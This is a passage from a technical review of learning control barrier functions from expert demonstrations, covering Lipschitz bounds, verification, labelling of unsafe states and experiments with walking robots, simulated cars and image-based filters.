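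Robey and colleagues point to a tighter method, LipSDP. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as turning the estimate into a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. The method uses known limits on the slope of each neuron's activation function. The choice of version matters because other researchers had reported counterexamples to one that uses full matrices, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts the method to diagonal matrices. The program also grows with the depth of the network. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a newer method called ECLipsE scales better and gives bounds that are nearly as tight.

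Bounds that hold only near one point can be lower still. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example of a function whose slope can reach 1, but whose average slope from one particular point to any other stays below 0.582. A label at that point would determine the sign of h over a ball 1.7 times as wide as the one given by the overall bound.

### What an estimated slope leaves unproved

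In the planar test, Robey and colleagues took the length of the gradient at each sample as the local value of L. But the gradient at a point describes the slope only there, and h may get steeper on the way to the next sample. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, state what a sound version requires. Within a distance ε of a point, a function can rise by at most

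‖gradient at the point‖ × ε + ½Kε²

where K is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes. The check in the planar test left out the second term. For the parabola above, K is about 20, so the missing term at the shell is about 0.01, against a margin of 0.3. The omission is probably harmless there, but a network with sharp bends between its samples could pass the same check and still be positive in part of the shell.

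Sampling can underestimate L, because the steepest slope it finds is never higher than the true maximum. The balls around the labels then look larger than they are, which can leave a gap in the shell and let the system leave D. A bound on L that is too high is less dangerous, though it produces false unsafe errors.

In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound how fast a network's gradient changes except by sampling. Researchers have since developed certified bounds. Entesari and Fazlyab go further and bound how fast the curvature changes, which gives tighter limits on h close to the sample.

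### Fixing the slope in advance, or doing without it

Wei and colleagues build L into the network instead of estimating it. They construct each hidden layer so that it cannot stretch distances, whatever its weights, and then multiply by a constant chosen in advance. If a barrier function were built this way, a researcher could calculate the margins and the buffer before training, which would end the cycle of guessing and retraining. Because h can be rescaled freely, the choice of constant does not by itself exclude any shape of C. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are less expressive than unconstrained ones.

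They also measured how long it takes to verify the trained functions over whole regions. Checking the sign of the function, which is the kind of check the shell needs, took 0.3 seconds for a system with two state variables and 9 seconds for one with eight. Checking its rate of change took 0.7 seconds for the smaller system and 9.5 hours for the larger one.

Other methods do not use a single L. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. They compute upper and lower bounds on h and its gradient in each region, and split any region where the bounds are too loose to be conclusive. This took 1.7 seconds for one network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size Robey and colleagues used for the aircraft, while an established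 solver needed more than ten minutes. Another network of that size, on a harder problem, took 36 minutes and required three million regions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) moves the check into training by using a loss that covers whole sets of states, so a function is valid once training converges.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses Lipschitz constants to certify a barrier function from random samples with a stated confidence, but its bound still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

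Region-by-region verification removes the need for a minimum buffer width. If a computer can prove that h is negative throughout the shell, the balls around the samples no longer have to cover the shell, and h can fall as steeply as the network allows. C can then extend almost to the edge of D. But Vertovec and colleagues verify h against an explicit safe set. A researcher with only demonstrations would have to verify it against the shell instead, and when C fills nearly all of D, a smaller error in the clearance assumption can make C unsafe.

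## Whether the system can stay inside the learned set

A correctly placed boundary is useless if no action keeps the system inside it. If no allowed action satisfies the derivative condition at a state in C, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution there.

The difficulty comes from limits on the action. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin et al., 2023) points out that with unlimited actions, any candidate function would satisfy the condition as long as the action appears in its derivative. Its example with limits is a vehicle that is near a wall and can change its speed by at most 1 m/s each second. A simple hand-written function lets the vehicle approach at a speed of up to α times its distance from the wall. With α = 1 per second, the vehicle may travel at 8 m/s when it is 8 m away, although it needs 32 m to stop. The function is valid only for α = 0,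 which forbids the vehicle from approaching the wall.

### The recorded action as a witness

One suitable action per state is enough, and Robey and colleagues use the demonstrator's action. The action uᵢ recorded at state xᵢ is certainly allowed, because the machine carried it out. It must satisfy the condition at xᵢ with the margin m₃, which they write as γ_dyn.

For the states between the recorded ones, hold uᵢ fixed and define

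q(x) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)uᵢ) + α(h(x))

The action uᵢ satisfies the condition wherever q is at least zero, and q is at least m₃ at xᵢ. If L_q is a Lipschitz constant of q, the covering argument used for the labels also shows that uᵢ satisfies the condition on the whole ball around xᵢ when ε ≤ m₃/L_q. Since the balls make up D, every state in D has an action that satisfies the condition. The filter may choose a different action, but its problem has a solution at every state in D.

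In the planar test, the margin and ball radius allowed q to change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance around a state with only the minimum margin. Robey and colleagues checked each state using the actual value of q there, which allows q to change faster where that value exceeds the minimum margin. Fast systems need denser recordings because speed multiplies any change in the gradient of h.

Model error reduces the margin. To account for it, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues subtract from q the length of h's gradient times a bound on the error. If the gradient has length 5 and the model may be wrong by up to 0.1, the recorded action needs an extra 0.5 of margin.

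### Why demonstrations should lead back from the edge

The edge of D belongs to the shell, so h is negative there, and so is α(h). Therefore q can be nonnegative there only if the recorded action increases h. Every recorded state whose ball reaches the edge of D must then have an action that leads back inwards.

Robey and colleagues advise that demonstrations should show how to move away from the unsafe set. Their planar data do this, and none of the recordings shows the system travelling out to the edges of the ring.

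Real demonstrators also move outward. For the robot on a rail, h falls by 5 per metre and is 0.05 at the 0.99 m mark. With α = 1 and m₃ = 0.01, h may fall there by at most 0.04 per second. A robot that passes this mark at 0.1 m/s on its way out makes h fall by 0.5 per second and incurs a penalty, even if it comes back a moment later and supplies a valid witness. A researcher could leave the outward actions out of the third term, since one witness is enough, but Castañeda and colleagues deliberately keep every recorded pair so that the filter permits as many actions as the data allow.

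Strong actuators help because h rises at a rate equal to its slope times the speed of the retreat. On the rail, where h has a slope of 5, a robot that reverses at 0.1 m/s raises h by 0.5 per second. A robot that can reverse at only 0.01 m/s would need a slope of 50 to raise h as quickly, and a steeper h requires denser samples everywhere.

These conditions are stricter than needed to keep the system in C. Castañeda and colleagues note that C stays invariant if the derivative condition holds on C alone. The stricter version also ensures that a system starting in D but outside C moves towards C.

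### Recordings that simply stop

Suppose many drivers drive the same 100 m of road at about 10 m/s, with slightly different speeds and distances from the centre. The recordings end at the 100 m mark because somebody switched off the recorder. The state includes the position along the road, so D is a tube with a far end, and the shell closes that end. The recorded states are 1 m apart and ε is 1 m, so this part of the shell begins at 101 m.

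The published conditions now contradict each other:

1. Some state early in a recording keeps its safe label, so h is positive there.
2. The derivative condition holds throughout D under the recorded actions. A car that repeats those actions therefore never sees h fall below zero.
3. If the car holds the last recorded action for another tenth of a second, it leaves D at 101 m, where the shell requires h to be negative.

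Changing α doesn't help, because α(0) = 0 and so h must not be decreasing when it reaches zero. Requiring the condition only on C doesn't help either, because the car starts in C and would have to cross its boundary.

The contradiction disappears only if h is negative along the whole recording, and then C contains none of it. The values of h also become unreasonably large in magnitude. Where h is negative, the condition forces it to rise along the recording, so with α = 1 per second and h = −0.1 at the exit, h must be about −2,200 ten seconds earlier. The near end of the tube does not cause this problem, because the condition allows h to rise as the car enters.

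From any state in the tube, the car must eventually leave. Every state has it moving forward at about 10 m/s, so it reaches the far end within ten seconds unless it brakes. If it brakes, it leaves the tube on the slow side, where the shell also labels states unsafe.

### Ways to avoid the conflict

The simplest remedy is to record demonstrations that form loops. The planar test uses circles, which have no end. Castañeda and colleagues recorded driving data in a corridor that forms a closed square and cut it into five-second pieces, so each piece ends where others continue. But a loop has to close in every state variable, so no lap returns to its starting state if that state includes battery charge.

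Drivers can also end a recording by braking to a stop. h does not change while the car stands still, so the condition at the last state becomes α(h) ≥ m₃, which a small positive h satisfies. The braking actions just before the stop serve as witnesses for nearby states in which the car is still rolling. Stopping keeps the car in C but doesn't bring it back from the outermost layer of D, where h is negative and standing still doesn't satisfy the condition. Some systems cannot stop. The two aircraft have a minimum speed, and the simulated car of Yang and Sibai has a fixed speed, so its recordings end at the goal with the car at full speed.

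A change of coordinates can remove the far end. For their lane-keeping test, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues replaced the car's position on the map with its distance from the lane's centre line and its heading relative to the lane. They did this to reduce the amount of data needed, but it also means that the state does not change over a mile of steady driving. The remaining variables must still settle or return to earlier values, so a recording that stops while the car is accelerating still has a far end in speed. An h that omits position along the road also cannot represent a lorry parked at the 80 m mark.

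Dropping the last states from the recordings achieves little. If the researcher redraws D, the car is still moving in the new last state. If the researcher keeps D and removes only the derivative condition at the dropped states, h can fall to zero near the end, but no recorded action shows that the car can stop there. Leaving out the lid is better justified when someone knows that the states beyond it are harmless, as in the aircraft test.

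The last option is to search over all allowed actions, because relying on the recorded one "may prove conservative", as Lindemann, Robey and colleagues put it. The search takes little computation because the derivative of h is linear in the action. If the allowed actions form a ball of radius 1, the best one adds the length of g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) to the derivative, and if they form a box, the best one is at a corner. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) picks the corner by simulating one step ahead with a second network, because the gradient of h is unreliable early in training. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2022) also searches for the states where the best action does worst, and trains on those.

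This solves the problem on the rail, because the robot can stop at the last mark whether or not the demonstrator did. It fails in the road tube because braking, though allowed, leads to slower states that are missing from the data and therefore labeled unsafe.

### Recordings cut just before a crash

A recording can also have the opposite fault and contain states from which failure can no longer be avoided. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h, 1 m from the kerb. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 30.9 m at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) and 8 m/s². Full braking over the last metre would only slow the car to 79 km/h at impact.

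Suppose the car approaches at constant speed and the recording stops 0.1 seconds before impact. The collision became unavoidable 1.4 seconds before impact. At ten states per second, the last thirteen recorded states are labelled safe even though the car can no longer avoid the collision from any of them. The clearance assumption does not exclude these states, because a car 5 m from a kerb is not breaking any rule.

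Castañeda and colleagues kept such states out of the data in both of their experiments. For the driving test, they collected the data by hand to make sure that no recording led to an unavoidable collision. For the other test, they generated random movements of a simulated robot and discarded those that hit the obstacle or left the room. This second check is enough only because the robot can stop at once, so it can avoid a collision from any state outside the obstacle, as Yang and Sibai observe of a similar robot.

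For other systems, trimming the recordings can help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that once failure becomes unavoidable, it follows within a fixed number of steps. Under that assumption, a researcher can delete that many steps from the end of each safe recording. Failure was still avoidable in every remaining state, because otherwise the recording would have included the failure.

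The number of steps depends on the machine and its surroundings. A car that can no longer avoid the kerb can take up to 2.8 seconds, or 28 states, to hit it when braking fully from 80 km/h. On ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², it can take 22 seconds, and stopping takes 247 m. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a car on a slope whose engine is too weak to climb back, so the time it has left depends on the slope. Sue and colleagues do not assume a fixed number, but their method learns from actual failures, which safe demonstrations do not contain. A trimmed recording ends with the car at full speed, which brings back the conflict at the far end.

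### What the fit does with contradictory demands

Training turns the conditions into penalties, so it returns a function even when no function satisfies them all. When the safe labels cover too much, according to So and colleagues, the learned set is larger than any set in which the system can stay, and the function violates the derivative condition. The filter then intervenes too late. Without unsafe points at the kerb, the labels and the recorded actions may not even conflict. If a demonstration shows a car rolling towards the kerb without braking, h need not fall along it, so the loss can be zero.

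In the road tube, too, the loss can be exactly zero. Let m₁ and m₂ be 0.1, and let h be 0.1 at all the recorded states but drop to −0.1 between 100 m and 101 m, in a gap where the loss has no samples. All the labels are correct, and q is 0.1 at each recorded state, well above m₃. When a car enters the gap at 10 m/s, h falls by 2 per second, and the recorded data contain no evidence that any action can prevent this. Only the test ε ≤ m₃/L_q detects the fault, because q falls from 0.1 to about −2 within a metre.

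A smoother network spreads out the drop, which makes the loss small instead of zero. If h falls evenly from 97 m to 101 m, three of the hundred recorded states violate the condition, by about 0.5 each. The filter has to act in those three states, but the average penalty is only 0.015, which looks like a good fit. Robey and colleagues therefore plotted the remaining margin at every sample, separately for the safe labels, the unsafe labels and the derivative condition.

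The loss can also be low when the learned set is empty. A function can satisfy the unsafe labels and the derivative condition everywhere without certifying any state as safe, as So and colleagues show. Only the safe labels rule this out, and the buffer removes them near the shell.

So and colleagues do not claim a safety guarantee without verifying the derivative condition. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* instead fixes the barrier function's value on the unsafe set by construction and monitors how the function changes while the system runs.

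Zero loss does not generally certify safety, but *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that it does when training is restricted to monotone networks, whose output can move in only one direction as an input grows. However, a monotone function cannot be positive on a bounded region and negative all around it, so it cannot fit a shell.

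## Relabelling the outermost demonstrations as unsafe

Random points seldom land in the shell when the state has many variables. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues still recommend uniform sampling when the shell has a simple shape, or when it is quick to check whether a point lies in it. Otherwise, they use a program to find the outermost recorded states and change their labels from safe to unsafe. The expert visited all of these states without harm, so the unsafe labels are false.

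### Finding the edge by counting neighbours

The k nearest neighbours of a recorded state are the k other states closest to it. Its reverse neighbours are the states that have it among their own k nearest. A state in the middle of the data can be a neighbour to states on every side. A state at the edge has other states on one side only, so it usually has fewer reverse neighbours. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues credit the idea to BORDER, a 2006 method for finding boundary points. Their version has four steps:

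1. Compute the distance between every pair of recorded states and store the results in a matrix.
2. List the k nearest neighbours of each state.
3. Count how many of these lists each state appears on.
4. Label a state unsafe if its count is at or below a threshold η.

(Their prose says "below" the threshold and their pseudocode "at most". The examples here follow the pseudocode.)

Take seven states at positions 1 to 7 on a line, with k = 2 and a threshold of 1.

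| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearest | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 5, 6 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The test flags states 1 and 7, which are the two ends. Now suppose that the states are unevenly spaced.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearest | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 9 | 10, 11 | 9, 11 | 9, 10 |
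| Count | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

This time the test flags only state 6, in the middle. If the line is a rail, the label makes h negative where the demonstrator crossed safely, and the filter blocks the robot there. The two ends keep their safe labels, so the labels allow h to stay positive beyond 11. If an obstacle begins at 12, C may contain part of it.

The test fails here because the count depends on how densely the states were recorded as well as where they lie, and recordings can be sparse for harmless reasons. For example, a recorder that stores ten states per second leaves wide gaps between them where the machine moves fast, so a quick, safe crossing looks like an edge.

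A larger k does not solve the problem. Suppose k is 200 and the data include one driver overtaking a cyclist, recorded as 50 states far from all the others. Each of these states can appear only on the neighbour lists of the other 49, because every state elsewhere has 200 closer neighbours. States appear on k lists on average, because each list has k entries, so a threshold that flags a large share of the data will probably be well above 49 and would label the whole manoeuvre unsafe.

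The distance matrix also limits how much data the method can handle, because its size grows with the square of the number of states. For 10,000 states it has 100 million entries, or 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A million states would take eight terabytes, or half that if each pair were stored only once. A grid over the shell grows faster, exponentially in the number of state dimensions, but the proof of safety needs samples as dense as the grid whichever method produces them.

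Calder, Park and Slepčev (2021) developed estimators for the direction of a boundary and a point's distance from it, along with a test for whether a point lies in a strip next to the boundary, all with rigorous error estimates. Replacing the neighbour count with one of these would locate the edge of the data more accurately, but it still wouldn't show where the safe region ends.

### The training loop

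Lindemann, Robey and colleagues designed the method for machines whose exact state is unknown. Each demonstration consists of a measurement (such as a camera image), a time and the expert's action. An estimator converts the measurement into an estimated state, and the edge test uses these estimates. This adds a bias, because the states that look outermost will often be those whose estimation errors point outwards.

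The program then removes the flagged states from the safe set and drops the safe label from any state within the buffer distance of a flagged one. This leaves a core of safe labels, a layer with no label and an outer layer of unsafe labels. Training uses the usual three-term loss. In the 2024 journal version, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues also adjust the weights during training, raising them on the terms whose conditions fail. If the result does not meet the validity conditions, the researcher changes the settings, including k and η, and starts again from the edge test.

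The derivative condition applies to every recorded action, including those at relabelled states. Besides the reserve for model error, it contains one for error in the estimated state:

∇h · (f + gu) + α(h) − ‖∇h‖(Δ_f + Δ_g‖u‖) − L_B Δ_x ≥ m₃

Here f, g and h are evaluated at the estimated state. Δ_f and Δ_g bound the model error, Δ_x bounds the estimation error, and L_B bounds how fast the terms before it change with the state. A function is a robust output control barrier function if it satisfies this condition with zero on the right-hand side for some allowed action at each measurement.

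As near the shell, the expert's action at a relabelled state must lead back inwards. With α(h) = h, an unsafe margin of 0.05 and m₃ = 0.01, the action must raise h by at least 0.06 per second, plus any reserve for error. Because h cannot fall below zero along a recording that meets the condition, the relabelled states must come at the beginning, as they do when a controller starts off-centre and steers back to the middle.

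### Unsafe points inside the data instead of outside

In the proof, the unsafe layer starts where the balls around the safe states end, but the algorithm takes its unsafe points from within the safe data. The 2021 version resolves this mismatch by deriving the unsafe layer N from the relabelled points and a spacing ε̄. The set D then consists of balls around only the remaining safe states, so the proof applies to a smaller region than the expert covered.

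Relabelling protects against some false safe errors that the shell allows. On the rail with one recorded state every 0.02 m up to 1.00 m, the test with k = 2 relabels the last state, so C has to end before 1.00 m. An obstacle at 1.01 m is outside C. A shell built with ε = 0.02 would start at 1.02 m, so C could include the first centimetre of the obstacle. With relabelling, the clearance assumption no longer has to hold beyond the last recorded state, only between recorded states. This is probably the best reason for a researcher without a written safety rule to use the method.

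Relabelling causes more false unsafe errors. C loses the relabelled states, which the expert showed to be safe, and may lose part of the buffer too. The effect depends on the shape of the data. If the states fill a ball evenly and the program relabels the outer 40% of them, it removes a layer 23% of the radius thick in two dimensions and 12% in four. If the states form a thin tube around a single path, they are all close to the edge, so the test provides no good way to choose among them.

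The protection also depends on the relabelled points enclosing the rest without gaps. In the second line example, they leave both ends open. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues note that ε̄ has a lower limit, since balls of that radius around the relabelled points must join into a closed layer. But the proof also requires ε̄ to be less than m₂/L. With a margin m₂ of 0.05 and a slope L of 0.5, the radius must be less than 0.1, so two relabelled points 0.3 apart leave an opening if no others lie between them.

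They suggest closing such openings with artificial points near the relabelled ones, which requires some of the sampling that relabelling was meant to avoid. To estimate ε̄, they propose measuring the distance from each data point to the nearest relabelled point and taking the maximum or the average. The average is a poor guide because the system can escape through a single opening, which an average can fail to reveal.

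### The variant for a walking robot

In their work on systems whose state can jump, Lindemann, Hu and colleagues used a grid of unsafe points for the bouncing ball but relabelled recorded states as unsafe for a walking robot. Their edge test is simpler than the reverse-neighbour count because it flags a state if fewer than a set number of other states lie within a fixed radius of it.

With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two neighbours, this test flags the ends of the evenly spaced line, as the reverse-neighbour test does. On the uneven line it flags 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11. These include both ends, but also the states beside the gaps, which leaves only two states labelled safe.

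Lindemann, Hu and colleagues tried the test on artificial data first. On points from bell-shaped distributions it marked the sparse outskirts. Such distributions have no edge, so the "boundary" was simply the place where the density fell below the chosen level. On a cube filled with a regular grid it picked out the surface, while on randomly scattered points it flagged most of each face but not all of it. (The settings they give for the random points, 70 neighbours within a radius of 0.13, cannot be right for 1,000 points in a unit cube. A ball of that size would contain about nine, and the test would flag everything.)

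The robot walks down a ramp on two legs. Its state consists of the angle and angular velocity of each leg. The researchers recorded 500 runs of an existing controller, each up to 750 steps of 0.01 seconds, which could give 375,000 states. A matrix of the distances between all pairs of these states would have 140 billion entries, but their pseudocode uses a search tree, which finds nearby states without computing every distance.

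They then applied the learned filter to a reference controller that produced no torque, and counted a run as a success if the robot took at least eight steps. Over a range of starting positions and speeds for the swinging leg, the filtered robot succeeded from a similar set of starts to the expert controller, including some from which the expert failed. This is encouraging because the leg positions that lead to a fall are hard to write down, and the unsafe labels came from the recordings alone. However, all runs began with the standing leg in the same state, so the test covers only some of the conditions a real walker could face.

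### Lane keeping in CARLA

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues tested their version in CARLA, a driving simulator. The learned function controlled the steering, and a built-in controller managed the speed. The state consisted of the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the sideways distance from the reference path and the heading error. The demonstrations came from an automatic controller that had access to the exact state and followed the path through a left turn on a training course.

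The settings were k = 200 and a threshold that relabelled 40% of the safe points as unsafe. The margins were 0.05 for both safe and unsafe labels and 0.01 for the derivative condition. The network had two layers, of 32 and 16 units.

The choice of distance metric could matter a great deal. In the researchers' car model, the speed settles at 20 km/h and the internal variable moves from 0 to about −17 as it does, while the sideways distance varies by only a few units. Unless someone rescales the variables, a state's nearest neighbours will mostly be states from the same stage of acceleration, and the states identified as outermost will have little to do with the edge of the lane.

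At each moment the filter chose the smallest steering input that satisfied the derivative condition. In effect, its reference controller always proposed driving straight ahead, so lane keeping depended entirely on the barrier function. The researchers started the car at various headings and sideways distances from the path, and compared its largest deviation with the expert's.

In the state-based version, the filter received the exact state. It was tested on the training course and on a second course that was not used to collect data, where one run ended in a collision. The collision shows that the method did not guarantee safety in practice, but one crash is not enough to tell whether the labels, the model or the fit was at fault.

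In the camera-based version, an 18-layer network estimated the sideways distance from dashboard images, and the filter received the other three variables exactly. The researchers set the error bound Δ_x to 0.5, based on the estimator's performance within 2 units of the path. Errors were larger farther out, where accuracy matters most, but a larger bound made the learned functions infeasible. The gap to the expert grew, as one would expect, since the expert uses the true state and the filter relies on an estimate from images. A function trained without margins for error did worse on the unseen course, which supports the robust form of the condition.

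The training loop requires checking the label margins, the derivative margin and the three conditions that relate the density of the data to the slopes. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues report that it was difficult to meet them all in CARLA, and they searched for settings until the car behaved satisfactorily. The proof also requires L_B to be an upper bound on the true rate of change, but they chose the constants that gave the best results in testing, so the evidence for the method is how the car drove.

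For the bouncing ball, Lindemann, Hu and colleagues did publish how often each condition held. The derivative margin held at every sample, the safe margin at 95.4% and the unsafe margin at 96.6%. The density conditions held at 98.7% to 100%. The proof requires 100% for every condition, so even this system, with two state variables and gridded data, fell slightly short.

Lane keeping is also an easy test for this kind of labelling. The middle of the demonstrated region is the middle of the lane, where the car is supposed to be, so a filter that wrongly rejects the outer states may even improve the driving. A robot that has to go around an obstacle needs some of the outer states, which may be why the robot in Yang and Sibai's later tests seldom reached its goal.

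## Counterexamples from actions the demonstrator was unlikely to take

Unlike the shell and the relabelling method, which choose unsafe points by their location, Castañeda and colleagues use the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator almost never took a certain action in a certain state, they label the state that the action leads to as unsafe. They call the result an in-distribution barrier function because it is meant to keep the system in states like those in the training data.

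### From a rare action to an unsafe label

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a model of the demonstrator's actions. For each state it gives a probability density over actions, built from several bell curves so that it can represent a driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.
2. During training, take a recorded state and draw candidate actions at random.
3. Keep the candidates whose density under the model is below a threshold p.
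4. Simulate each of these for one time step.
5. Label the resulting states unsafe and use them in the second term of the loss.

This method requires recorded actions and a model of the dynamics, but not a ball radius or a search for the edge of the data. This helps when the state is a list of numbers that a network has extracted from a camera image, because a distance of 0.05 has no clear meaning in that space.

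The idea comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real samples from made-up ones. One use is to fit an energy-based model, a network whose output is low near the data and high elsewhere. A barrier function must instead be high near the data, low elsewhere, and zero at the boundary, so Castañeda and colleagues use terms with margins instead of a standard contrastive loss.

The generated counterexamples should lie close to the data because h can cross zero anywhere in the gap between the points labeled safe and those labeled unsafe, as in the rail example with a large ball radius. Simulating a single time step keeps this gap small, because no action can move the system far in a fraction of a second.

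### Threshold, time step and number of candidates

Suppose a demonstrator holds a robot at the zero mark of a rail by making small corrections. The robot's action is its velocity, with a top speed of 1 m/s, and each time step lasts 0.1 s. The corrections follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s.

With p = 0.1, every speed above about 0.15 m/s counts as unlikely, so the unsafe labels start 1.5 cm from the mark and end at 10 cm, the farthest the robot can get in one step. With p = 10⁻⁸, they start at 3.2 cm. Raising p therefore shrinks the learned set, but dividing p by ten million only about doubles the starting distance, because the tails of a bell curve fall quickly. Doubling the time step doubles both the starting and ending distances.

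The threshold and the time step together therefore serve the same purpose as ε. An obstacle 1 cm from the mark could be inside C at either threshold. The clearance assumption remains but is harder to see because nobody has chosen a distance.

The threshold also depends on units, because it applies to a probability density rather than a probability. Measuring speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second makes every density a hundred times smaller. The highest density in the example then falls from 8 to 0.08, so with p still at 0.1, even the demonstrator's most common action would count as unlikely.

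Drawing more candidates fills the band of unsafe labels more densely but doesn't give these labels more weight, because the loss averages over them. The method draws new candidates throughout training, so even a few per state eventually cover the band, although this takes longer when the action has many components.

### When one place carries both labels

If the demonstrator drives the robot from 0 to 1 m at about 0.2 m/s, with the same spread of speeds as before, the recorded states are 0.02 m apart.

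From 0.50 m, reversing at 0.2 m/s for one step takes the robot back to 0.48 m, where it was a tenth of a second earlier. The demonstrator never reversed, so the model gives this action a density of about 10⁻¹³. Even with a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the method labels 0.48 m unsafe, although that position already has a safe label and the demonstrator passed through it on every trip.

With p = 10⁻⁸ and candidates spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s, about 94% of the unsafe labels fall between 0 and 1 m, on track that the demonstrator crossed safely. No h can satisfy both a safe and an unsafe label at the same point, so the result depends on which label carries more weight there. Recording the return trip would teach the model that reversing at 0.2 m/s is normal, but driving forward at 0.6 m/s would still be rare and lead from 0.50 m to another recorded state.

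Yang and Sibai found overlapping labels of this kind in two systems with two state variables, a robot that passes an obstacle and an inverted pendulum. They expect the problem to matter less in high-dimensional state spaces, since it arises when expert states lie close together. Simple geometry supports this expectation. If 10,000 recorded states are scattered evenly in a box with sides of length 1, a made-up point is almost certain to lie within 0.05 of a recorded state in two dimensions, but the chance is less than one in a thousand in six dimensions.

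Demonstrations follow paths rather than being scattered evenly, so a robot that can reverse immediately can go back to states it has already visited, however many variables describe them. A system with momentum is less likely to return to a recorded state in one step, because braking for one step leaves it moving forward at a speed that the recordings may not contain.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data*, report mixed results. They trained in-distribution barrier functions for a robot that must pass an obstacle, and used them to filter a controller that imitates safe recordings. When the state was the robot's position, the filter cut the share of runs that reached the goal from 93.6% to 7.8%. When the robot worked from images, that share rose from 92% to 98%, and the share of runs with a collision fell from 22% to 10%. Tabbara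 and Sibai attribute this difference to the trajectories lying farther apart in the image task. Since the network compressed each image to four numbers, spacing seems to matter more than dimension.

Results on larger systems are less encouraging. Tabbara and Sibai also tested a simulated swimmer with eight state variables and a one-legged hopper with eleven, both with a speed limit. They tried two network sizes and thresholds from 10⁻⁸ up to a value that labels every sampled state unsafe. In every case, the five controllers broke the limit more on average with the filter than without it. In Yang and Sibai's benchmark, a drone with six state variables crashed in most runs. The method can still fail in higher dimensions, even if the added dimensions remove the overlap.

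The damage also depended on which controller the filter was correcting. For the swimmer, the average cost, which measures time spent over the limit, rose only from 0.12 to 0.19 with the controller that imitates safe recordings, but from 1.65 to 11.75 with a controller trained by a different method. The action model was trained on the same safe recordings, so the imitating controller seldom proposes actions to which the model assigns low probability.

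### Two tests with camera images

Castañeda and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks in which the filter receives only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. An encoder network converts each image, along with the previous state and action, into a short list of numbers that serves as the state x. A second network learns how x changes with the action u, in the form f(x) + g(x)u, so that the filter remains a quadratic program. The whole calculation takes less than 5 milliseconds per time step.

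In the first task, viewed from above, a round robot with a radius of 1 m moves around a 10 by 10 m room with a 4 by 4 m obstacle in the middle. The data consist of 5,000 two-second, collision-free trajectories of random actions. The reference controller heads straight for a goal, through the obstacle if necessary. Over 20 five-second runs, the robot was in collision or outside the room 46.7% of the time without the filter and 0.28% with it.

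In the second task, a car drives along a square corridor, seen from the driver's position. The data are 450 five-second segments of human driving, less than 40 minutes in total. The reference controller drives straight ahead at 3.5 m/s. Over twenty 50-second runs, the share of time the car spent touching a wall fell from 81% to 1.56%.

They compared the filter with two simpler ones. The density filter uses the action model directly. It draws 200 random actions and, among those with a density above a threshold, picks the one closest to the reference controller's proposal. It received the true state instead of images, which gave it an advantage. The ensemble filter selects actions the same way, but accepts an action if several separately trained dynamics models agree closely enough on its effect. When no action qualifies, both let the reference controller's proposal through. Intervention in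 the table is the squared change to the action, summed over time, with each action component scaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Filter | Room: time in collision | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Density, loosest threshold | 35.6% | 86 | 21.9% | 714 |
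| Density, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble, best threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The comparison with the density filter is the most informative because both methods start from the same kind of action model. The barrier function produced fewer collisions with much less intervention, even though it worked from images. A density filter checks only whether the next action is normal, so it corrects unusual but harmless actions and cannot plan around a wall. The ensemble barely helped, probably because its models' predictions can agree even when the robot is heading for an obstacle.

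The success in the room may be due to how the demonstrations were collected. The labels should otherwise overlap badly, because the robot can change its velocity at once and the data contain half a million closely spaced states. Random actions cover nearly every direction of travel in open floor, so few actions there are rare. Near the obstacle, discarding the trajectories that hit it removed the actions that lead into it, so the rare actions would largely be the dangerous ones. The demonstrators in Yang and Sibai's work headed for a goal, which makes almost every other action rare, even if it is harmless.

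Both tasks also suit the method because neither requires a large safe region that is missing from the data. Random motion probably covered most of the free floor, and a corridor has little room for safe driving that a person would not have shown.

Castañeda and colleagues call their function "CBF-like" and do not claim to guarantee that the system stays in any particular set, because training covers only a finite number of points. In the room, the system was still in collision 0.28% of the time, or 14 of 5,000 time steps.

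### Lowering the barrier value without a hard label

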